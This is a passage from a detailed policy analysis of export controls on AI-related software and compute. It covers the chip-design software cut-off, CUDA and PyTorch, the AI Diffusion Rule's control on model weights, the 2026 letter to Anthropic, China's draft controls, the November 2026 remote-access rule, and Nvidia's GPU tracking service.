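Customers could apparently keep using the tools they had already licensed, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to its story. This fits the way licence keys work. If a company's three-year licences expire at an even rate, a 40-day cut-off would end about 4% of them (40 ÷ 1,095), while a one-year ban would end a third. Few licences would have expired during the 2025 cut-off, so most customers lost only updates, support and the chance to expand.

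The cut-off did some damage, including to the suppliers. According to Reuters, Synopsys reported quarterly revenue of $1.74 billion in September, below analysts' expectations, and its shares fell by nearly 18.5% in after-hours trading. On the earnings call, chief executive Sassine Ghazi said that the restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China". The shortfall was in the part of the business that sells ready-made circuit designs, which depends heavily on customers starting new chips. Ghazi also blamed problems at a large chip-making customer, so the figures don't show how much of the shortfall the ban caused. Synopsys (2026) reported in August 2026 that this part of the business was growing again.

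A supplier can also fail to enforce a control. In July 2025 Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed technology to organisations developing supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. According to BIS (2025), which imposed a $95 million penalty, the subsidiary broke the rules 56 times between 2015 and 2020 by supplying an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. The buyer had the tools for years despite the control, but the government could identify the seller, the buyer and the individual transactions, which it could rarely do for an anonymous download.

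### How Chinese suppliers responded

Shares in Chinese EDA companies jumped when news of the letters broke, Yicai Global reported, but the companies' sales grew more slowly. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, had revenue of 566 million yuan (about $85 million) in the first half of 2026, up 12.95% on the same period of 2025, according to 证券时报's *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位*. That was roughly 5% of Synopsys's revenue in a single quarter the year before. Empyrean spent 72.61% of its revenue on research and made a loss.

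The 13% rise is modest, but it may understate the effect of the ban, because chip designers rarely change tools in the middle of a project and they regained access to the American ones after six weeks. The scare gave Chinese suppliers a reason to fill the gaps in their range, which they have mostly tried to do by buying other companies. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition* (Li, 2026) describes Empyrean's plan to buy control of Easy-Logic, a specialist in simplifying logic networks. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) lists verification, placement and routing as further gaps. A chip designer needs all of these steps, so a supplier that lacks one cannot fully replace Synopsys.

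Huawei has also been developing its own tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above since before the ban. Qiyunfang, a company linked to Huawei, claimed in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers used its EDA software, but nobody had verified the figure, according to Xataka. In 2026 Huawei proposed stacking a chip's logic in several layers to make up for the advanced manufacturing machines it cannot buy. Chinese EDA suppliers have since begun to write tools for this approach, although analysts quoted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) expect this to be difficult. A Peking University prototype cut the total length of wiring by 30% in its developers' early tests.

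American suppliers still want to sell in China. Synopsys agreed in September 2026 to develop an AI model for chip design with OpenAI. It is now looking for Chinese AI labs to help it build similar tools for China, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cites Nikkei Asia.

### Why the same letter would do less to CUDA

BIS could send Nvidia a letter naming CUDA, which would avoid the difficulty of defining the software by function. This would have less effect than the chip-design software cut-off because Nvidia gives CUDA away and has no continuing commercial relationship with most of its users. PyTorch has no owner that could cut off access by refusing to supply it, and the export regulations don't cover it because it is published software.

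| Property | EDA software | CUDA | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Three companies with about three-quarters of the market | Nvidia alone | Anyone may host and distribute it |
| Users known to the supplier | Yes, through contracts and accounts | Mostly not | No |
| Payment | Rental, often for about three years | Free | Free |
| Expiry | Timed licence keys | No key | No key |
| Need for updates | High: each new factory process needs new support | High for new GPUs, lower for those already installed | Moderate: updates are public, and a fork can continue |
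| Direct support | Portal and engineers, which suppliers can withdraw | Public forums; engineers for some large customers | Public issue tracker |
| Substitutes | Chinese tools with gaps; open tools for older processes | Rival chips with their own software; AI models make porting cheaper | Copies of the same code |
| Position under the EAR | Listed under several ECCNs | Probably covered, classification unclear | Outside, as published |
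| Immediate effect of a cut-off | Sales, updates and support stop; existing keys run until they expire | New downloads stop; existing copies run indefinitely | None without a change to the regulations |

Nvidia could add timed keys to future versions of CUDA, as it does for software that lets several virtual computers share a GPU. But CUDA attracts developers in large part because anyone can download and use it for free without asking permission, and old versions would still run without a key.

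Even for EDA, timed keys give only partial protection, because people crack licence checks and circulate pirated copies. But a cracked tool receives no support for a factory's next process, and a chip designer who sends the factory a layout made with one risks being caught. The continuing link with the factory protects EDA suppliers better than the key does. CUDA's nearest equivalent to that link is the driver for each new generation of GPU, but once copied, a driver works on any machine.

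### "Any and all critical software"

China expanded its controls on rare earths on 9 October 2025. The next day Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, and wrote that on the same date "we will impose Export Controls on any and all critical software" (Fortune, 2025). He later told reporters that "a lot more" than software could face controls (S&P Global, 2025).

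Twelve days later, Alper, Martina and colleagues (2025) reported in *US mulls curbs on exports to China made with US software* that officials were considering a plan to restrict shipments to China, from anywhere in the world, of goods that contained American software or were made with it. The plan could have covered products from laptops to jet engines. "Everything imaginable is made with U.S. software," one of their sources said. The plan was modeled on the controls on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which covered foreign goods made with American technology or software. Officials were also discussing narrower options, and one source thought the administration might announce the plan only to put pressure on China.

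A White House official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that broad software restrictions were under discussion (*US Considers Broad Software Curbs on China, White House Says*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said any such controls would probably be coordinated with the other G7 countries. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, told Alper and colleagues that software was a natural source of leverage but that the controls would be extraordinarily difficult to implement and would hurt American industry.

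The administration did not define "critical software" or explain why it hadn't. It had only three weeks, and officials disagreed over how hard to press China. Vagueness may also have been useful, since a list of products would have shown Chinese companies which ones were safe. The US standards agency NIST had defined the term in 2021, but to identify the programs that federal agencies should protect most carefully from hackers. Its definition centres on software with special privileges or control over access to data and networks. Nvidia's GPU driver would fit, because part of it runs inside the operating system's kernel. Chip-design tools, which the US had just cut off from China, probably would not, and neither would PyTorch.

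### A download on 1 November

If a Chinese student had installed PyTorch on a Linux computer that day, BIS would first have had to decide whether "any and all" included published software. If the phrase excluded it, the control would have covered only the Nvidia libraries that came with PyTorch. If the phrase included it, BIS would have faced the free-speech objection to requiring licenses for public code.

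BIS would also have had to specify who was exporting the files: Nvidia, which had put its libraries on PyPI; the American non-profit that runs PyPI; or a Chinese mirror that might have supplied the student's copy. The EDA suppliers could comply with their letters by closing accounts, but anyone can download from PyPI without an account.

Updates to software already in use in China would have needed a separate decision, and probably an exception for security fixes like the one BIS made for Huawei's phones.

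The plan to control goods made with American software would have raised the hardest questions about AI. Suppose a German company trained a model in PyTorch and built it into a factory robot for a Chinese customer. If the regulations continued to exclude published software, using PyTorch would not make the robot subject to them. The Russian controls had this exclusion, and Russian developers could still download PyTorch. Without it, a large share of the world's AI products would have needed an American licence to reach China. The German company might not know which open-source packages its suppliers had used.

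The announcement itself would have weakened any control on free software, because it gave Chinese users three weeks to download whatever they could. The EDA companies, by contrast, had received their letters without public warning.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Busan, South Korea, two days before the 1 November deadline. Under their truce, China suspended its October controls on rare earths and the United States dropped the planned 100% tariff. The American commitments in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) do not mention software, but the administration issued no software rule by the deadline. It did suspend for a year an existing rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

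In November 2026, the United States and China extended their truce by two months, to 10 January 2027 (The National, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Washington also kept its suspension of the ownership rule (Global Times, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). Later that month, Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

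## Model weights and hosted models: AI software that could be defined

The Trump administration never defined "critical software", but governments have found AI models easier to describe than frameworks or CUDA. A model's abilities depend on its weights, a file that usually one company made. The company can keep that file on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, handling every request itself. The US government tried to control a class of weights in January 2025 and access to two particular models in June 2026. China drafted controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. Neither the January 2025 rule nor the Chinese draft covers models that developers have released openly, which gives developers a reason to publish.

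### Why BIS chose weights over code

BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it limited how many advanced chips each country could import. It also created ECCN 4E091, the first export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

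In explaining the rule, BIS distinguished a model's weights from its architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical operations) and from the code that implements the architecture. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and reverse engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. A foreign laboratory with PyTorch and a published architecture still needs trained weights, without which the model's output is meaningless. Training them takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and the chip controls already made those chips hard to get.

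### How ECCN 4E091 counted

The entry covered the weights, or "parameters", of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". The count included calculations in the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the data.

BIS gave a small example of the counting. Take a network with a single layer and N parameters. Running one piece of data forward through it takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

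operations = 6 × N × D

Will DePue used the same factor of six to estimate DeepSeek's chip numbers. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The GPUs that trained V3 in about 57 days would have needed more than four and a half years to reach the threshold, so the entry affected only developers with much larger clusters.

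BIS set the threshold there because weights below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models. It called the number of operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. One weakness of the proxy is that a developer with better methods can reach the same performance with fewer operations.

Nobody can determine the count from the file itself, either, because it depends on how the developer made the file. An exporter can find a chip's TPP on its data sheet, but for weights, BIS would have had to rely on the developer's records or on estimates like DePue's.

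The drafters anticipated one way a developer could get around the threshold, which was to train a large model, have it write text, and train a second model on that text. Under 4E091, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

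Suppose a company trains a closed model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses another 10²⁴ to generate text with it, and uses that text for 15% of the training of a new model, which takes 8 × 10²⁵. Neither model reaches the threshold alone, but the new one counts as 8 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ + 0.1 × 10²⁵ = 1.31 × 10²⁶, which exceeds it. If the company had published the first model's weights, the total would have been 8.1 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

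### Who could receive the weights

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required exporters to get a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would presumptively refuse applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the listed countries could receive weights without a licence, even at their sites elsewhere, except in Macau and Country Group D:5.

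One of that exception's security conditions covered any interface fast enough to transfer the whole model out within six months. The company had to narrow such an interface to a reviewed, well-defined channel. For a model the size of V3, stored as 671 billion 16-bit numbers, the threshold is about 85 kilobytes per second.

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, treating a data centre as a kind of plant. If the data centre's chips were subject to the EAR and on the control list, any weights above the threshold trained there were too.

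None of this applied to people who only used a model. Companies could keep selling access to their most advanced models worldwide through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' programs send requests to a model. BIS wanted to control where the model weights were kept while leaving the benefits of the models available.

### The three exemptions, with an example

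4E091 did not cover published weights, under the same definition of "published" that keeps PyTorch outside the EAR. BIS reasoned that no open model was then known to have passed 10²⁶ operations and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now", citing independent safety researchers and small companies that had built leading translation tools on open models.

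Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, because there would be no reason to steal them. The exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published training methods. This threshold could rise as better open models appeared, but later improvements in training methods could not lower it. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

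The text did not require the best published model to be American. A strong enough model published by a laboratory in Hangzhou could therefore have removed the control from closed weights in California.

The last exemption covered closed models that developers derived from open ones. It ended if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the open model's training operations, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, 25% is 2 × 10²⁵, so the limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵. A company that added 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would have a model with a total of 1.04 × 10²⁶, above the main threshold but still exempt.

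If training the open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the percentage limit is the higher one, at 5 × 10²⁵. A company that adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations is exempt, but one that adds 6 × 10²⁵ needs a licence to export its version, unless that version is still weaker than the best open model.

Those figures are based on 25% of the operations used to train the open model. The wording could also mean 25% of the combined total, since the rule defines operations to include later training. On that reading, the company could add about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the version with 6 × 10²⁵ would be exempt. BIS would have had to clarify the wording for any company near the limit.

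### A definition that nobody tested

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally repealed it 18 months later, through a rule on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the new rule, BIS wrote that the earlier one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

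The administration objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries. Those objections apply more to the worldwide licensing of chips than to 4E091, which affected very few companies, so the repeal is weak evidence that a control on weights is unworkable. But BIS never had to classify a model or catch a leak under 4E091, so there is no evidence that the control works either.

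Theft would have been the hardest problem for a licence requirement on model weights. BIS warned that people can copy and move weights with basic computer equipment, and that a single diversion could make further spread difficult to stop. A licence requirement gives a company a legal reason to guard its weights, but has little effect on someone who has already stolen them.

### The letter to Anthropic

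On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to the American company Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the control on 30 June.

Like the 2025 letters to chip-design companies, this letter avoided the problem of definition. The department did not have to describe a class of software or a threshold, because it could name the models and the only company that offered them. The letter also reversed the approach of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restricted where weights were stored but not the use of hosted models.

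The letter used the broad term "foreign person", which in the EAR means anyone, wherever they live, who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A French student in Boston is therefore a foreign person. A company can guess a user's country from an internet address, but not their citizenship, and it knows even less about people who reach its model through another company's product. Checking every user's documents would have taken much longer than switching the models off.

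The requirement could also apply to foreign engineers employed by American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had addressed this by exempting permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the listed allied countries.

### Legal grounds for controlling a hosted model

A company that receives a letter like this has to work out what it would be exporting. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control exports of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. When someone in London sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer is sent to London.

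BIS had drawn the same distinction for cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A customer using a hosted model has even less control than one renting a computer, because the hosted model's customer cannot choose what program runs.

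Another possible ground is the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This would explain a requirement that depends on nationality. But the rule applies when the person can inspect the technology or source code, and a chatbot's user sees neither the weights nor the program. Some answers might contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a listed machine part. That could justify requiring a licence to release those answers, but hardly to release others.

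The department's strongest legal basis is probably its power over what Americans do. The Act lets it regulate certain activities of "US persons", including American companies, even when no item crosses a border. These include support for weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military-intelligence services. BIS can require a licence for such support by letter, as it did for chip-design software. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a military network might fall under this power. The letter's breadth is a problem, because it covered every foreign person and the power concerns a short list of dangerous uses.

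The department's defenders could answer that a hosted model's users are anonymous, so the company cannot tell which ones are dangerous, and only a licence requirement for all of them would work. This is a serious argument about risk, but accepting it would turn a narrow power into a general one over online services.

BIS added to the doubt by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale reads this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed the bill. Even if it did, the bill deals with remote access to controlled items, so it might not settle whether a hosted model's answer to a question is an export.

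Challenging such a letter in court is difficult. The Act exempts the department's export decisions from most of the law under which courts ordinarily review agencies, so a company would have to argue that the department had gone beyond its statute or the Constitution. The letter lasted 18 days, which left little time for a challenge. The episode showed that a government can cut off a hosted model almost at once, which it could not do with PyTorch or with copies of CUDA, but that doing so may also cut off the developer's American customers.

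### China's draft of October 2026

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published a draft on 16 October 2026 that proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

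Much like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft would control a model's weights but not its use as a hosted service. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, for example by copying the weights to a data centre in Singapore, but not to let people abroad use the model through a website, an app or an API. Both governments evidently want to encourage the spread of their companies' AI services, and see the danger as losing possession of the model.

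China had used a similar control before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance kept its recommendation software private, so transferring it would take a contract with a buyer and a handover, which the Chinese government could block.

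The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It would therefore not cover TileLang and the kernels that DeepSeek has published, whichever 23 technologies the final list contains. Open-source exports would also get simplified licensing. A developer who wants to publish something new from the list would apparently still have to go through a procedure first, though a lighter one than for a private sale.

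The American rule had no such step. It included an "exemption for intentional publication", so a developer could post the largest model in the country without telling BIS. Both rules stop at open release, but the Chinese draft seems to keep a check just before it.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This gives the ministry a record of who exports what while it decides how strict to be.

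| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter to Anthropic | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | The weights of closed models | Access to two named models | 23 listed AI technologies |
| Who could withhold it | The few developers with very large clusters | Anthropic alone | The Chinese companies that hold each technology |
| How to tell what was covered | 10²⁶ training operations | The names of the models | The list, and whether the technology is already public |
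| Use through an app or API | Free | Licence needed for any foreign person | Free |
| Open release | Free | Unsettled | Existing releases exempt; simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| What happened | BIS never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026 | Lifted after 18 days | Still a draft, with advance registration in the meantime |

### The incentive to publish

Suppose an American start-up had trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations while 4E091 was in force, and a hospital group in Brazil wanted to run it on its own servers. BIS would probably have refused a licence to export the weights, because Brazil was not among the listed countries. The hospitals could not have used the start-up's API instead if patients' records had to stay on site. But the start-up could have posted the weights on a public website, where both the hospitals and the Chinese armed forces could have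 downloaded them without a licence.

The rule thus put its heaviest burden on sharing a model with one known customer, while leaving release to the whole world unburdened. To claim the exemption, the start-up would have had to give up control of the file by making it public, because a file that only the hospital can get is not published.

The incentive to publish weights was probably weak for the leading American companies. Their weights are their most valuable property, and they could already earn money abroad through APIs and supply customers based in the allied countries. The incentive mattered more for developers that had no large API business, or that earned their income from chips, consulting or cloud services, because they lose less by giving a model away. The counting rules also encouraged publication, since a company that published the model it used to generate training data no longer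 had to count that model's training.

A control on hosted access could give companies a much stronger incentive to publish their weights. Under 4E091 a company could still sell access through its API, but under a letter like Anthropic's it could not sell access abroad at all. Publishing the weights might then look like the only way to reach foreign users, unless the government used another letter to forbid it. Forbidding publication would raise the free-speech objection from the Bernstein case.

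The objection would be weaker for weights than for PyTorch, because people read source code but don't read the hundreds of billions of numbers in a model. In that respect, weights look more like the firearm files that the EAR still cover after publication. Developers could answer that researchers study weights and that publishing them is part of how the field reports results. No American court appears to have decided the question.

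BIS could have removed the incentive by adding a third exception to the exclusion for published items, so that the controls also covered open weights above the same threshold. That would have burdened the researchers and small companies whose work BIS had praised, and it would not have restricted open models from China. As those models improved, the exemption for weaker models would have covered more closed American weights, but American developers still could not have published comparable ones unless BIS extended the exemption to open releases.

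The same question has come up outside export law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release, and in August officials previewed it to companies as voluntary government reviews. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework exempted open-weight models but that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to them. While reviews are voluntary, the exemption gives a developer little reason to change its plans. If reviews became compulsory and the exemption stayed, a developer could avoid one by releasing its model's weights openly, which is the only form of release it cannot reverse.

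The Chinese draft exempts what is already public, so a laboratory that expects one of its techniques to be on the final list has a reason to publish it before the list takes effect. Advance registration may deter some early publication. But DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories already publish their models routinely, and withdrawing a paper or public repository would not remove the copies people abroad have made.

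## The remote-access rule of November 2026: controlling the chip instead of the software

The rule that repealed BIS's control on model weights also introduced a control on renting out the computing power of AI chips. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. A data centre outside the United States may now need an American licence to rent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The requirement depends on the chips and on who uses them, so BIS did not have to define a framework, a kernel library or a model.

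### Renting a chip without receiving any software

Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement remained in force after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). But renting computing on these chips to customers in China seemed to be allowed. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and The National Law Review (2026) links this to new data centres that rented computing to those customers.

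Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia. The data centre's operator has already installed Nvidia's driver and probably offers a ready-made package with CUDA and PyTorch. Engineers in Shanghai log in, upload their training program and data, and start the run. PyTorch's dispatcher calls cuBLAS in Malaysia, and only progress messages and the trained weights come back to China. An order to Nvidia to stop supplying CUDA to China would not affect this customer.

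BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing had placed such a service outside the EAR. The new rule relies instead on the chip, the one controlled item that did cross a border. According to its *News and Updates* (2026), BIS aims to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that they can use at the data centre.

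Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,832, so the number of chips at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can rent Chinese companies 757 of these chips (11,984,824 TPP) without reaching the threshold, but 758 (12,000,656 TPP) exceed it. Newer chips reach it sooner, as the figures in The National Law Review show:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
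|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 GPUs (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 GPUs (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold would have slowed DeepSeek's V3 but not prevented it. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. On 757 H100s, the same work would take about 3,680 hours, or five months instead of two. Estimates by Will DePue for the V4 models start at 1,000 Blackwell GPUs, about three times the number of B200s that would now require a licence.

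BIS also counts chips across "linked" data centres that share work, even if only a network connects them. A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one training run among three centres. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators for separate jobs, it may stay below the threshold at each.

An older provision, section 744.23, can apply below the threshold. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now reads this to include a company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese laboratory stays below the new threshold, at about 9.5 million TPP, but the laboratory uses more than half of its computing power. Renting the laboratory 800 chips from a centre with 10,000 would exceed the threshold, at about 12.7 million TPP, even though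 they are only 8% of the centre's capacity.

### What the rule leaves out

The National Law Review points out that the new section does not apply to chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported. A Chinese laboratory could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule that restricts it in Malaysia.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese video or shopping company can rent any number of chips abroad for this purpose if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Since the same GPUs can do both jobs, BIS would depend on the operator to notice if a customer switched from one to the other.

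The rule does cover some uses of hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also required when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. If a Singaporean start-up runs a chatbot for Chinese businesses on 1,000 rented H100s, the data centre may need a licence even though its own customer is Singaporean. BIS needed a measure of a model's abilities to control model weights, but not to write this control.

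### Checks on the customer's customers

Nvidia often sells chips to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, which may rent to a cloud company that rents to a laboratory. At a Senate committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

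BIS has responded by making the seller look further along this chain. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

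The obligations continue after delivery. Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS treats the decision to rent chips to a prohibited customer as such a change, even though the chips don't move. A Malaysian operator that never imported anything can break the rule by accepting a prohibited customer.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, which is awkward for operators that have to apply.

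BIS also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because it considers the risk of diversion from these countries too high. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to another article in The National Law Review (2026), the reports must include each chip's TPP, the quantity, the parties' ultimate parents and the final destination.

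The rule is much easier to enforce than a limit on downloads, because data centres have addresses, electricity contracts and paying customers, and their operators need further shipments from Nvidia. Its obvious weakness is hidden ownership. A broker with no visible link to China can rent the chips and pass on access. The rule covers access through intermediaries, but the operator has to discover the arrangement.

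### Whether BIS had the authority

The legal case for the rule starts with the chip, because an American chip remains subject to the EAR after export. BIS has long restricted what people abroad may do with such items. If a buyer may not move a GPU to a weapons laboratory, BIS can argue that the buyer may not let the laboratory use it over the internet either.

The objection to the rule is that BIS is regulating a service, often one that a foreign company provides to a foreign customer. WilmerHale describes this as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act. According to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill would explicitly give BIS that authority, but it has not become law.

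BIS's reading of the older section 744.23 is harder to defend, because BIS presents it as what the 2023 text always meant. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice when they rented out computing may now learn that they were breaking the rules. BIS wants violators to report themselves.

A foreign operator may obey even if it doubts a court would uphold the rule, because losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips would hurt it more than losing a few customers. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule explicit legal authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

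### What "associated software" covers

Section 744.24 also applies to software and technology "associated" with the listed chips and servers. "Associated" naturally reads as a reference to the existing software entries, 3D001 and 4D090, which do not cover CUDA or Nvidia's driver. On this reading, sending factory test software to a restricted data centre would need a licence, but sending a new version of cuBLAS would not.

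A broader reading would include any software the chips need to work. Nvidia would then need a licence to give a driver update to a data centre that rented too many chips to Chinese companies. That would let BIS put pressure on operators that already have their chips, and BIS could write the broader reading into the final rule. PyTorch would remain outside the rule on either reading because it is published.

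### Software that reports where a chip is

Nvidia has begun to monitor its chips through its Fleet Intelligence service, which uses an agent, a small program that a data centre's staff install on their servers. According to Nvidia, the agent sends information about the GPUs' condition to Nvidia's cloud, cannot change the server's settings, and has public source code so that customers can inspect what it collects.

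The service can also verify that a GPU is genuine. The GPU measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the result with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on request. Only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations can prove their identity this way. The H100 and H200 can only report their condition, which matters because smugglers have dealt heavily in older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, that traced $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and chips of the type used in the RTX 4090 through the region's trade routes.

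Nvidia has estimated a GPU's location from the time it takes to respond over the network. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a GPU answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the GPU is within 500 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in China, because even Hainan, its southern island province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network or a deliberate delay can make a nearby chip look distant. The method also needs proof that the answer came from the right GPU, since any computer in Singapore could otherwise reply for a chip in Shenzhen.

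A chip that stops reporting is harder to trace. Release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe a "last seen" time for each machine and an optional setting that removes machines from the list after a long time offline but keeps a record of the removals. If it stopped reporting, a server shipped to China would look the same as one that had broken down or that its owner had disconnected for security, so Nvidia or BIS would have to send someone to check.

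Nvidia initially let customers choose whether to use the service, so Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling. In early November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the service. It said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

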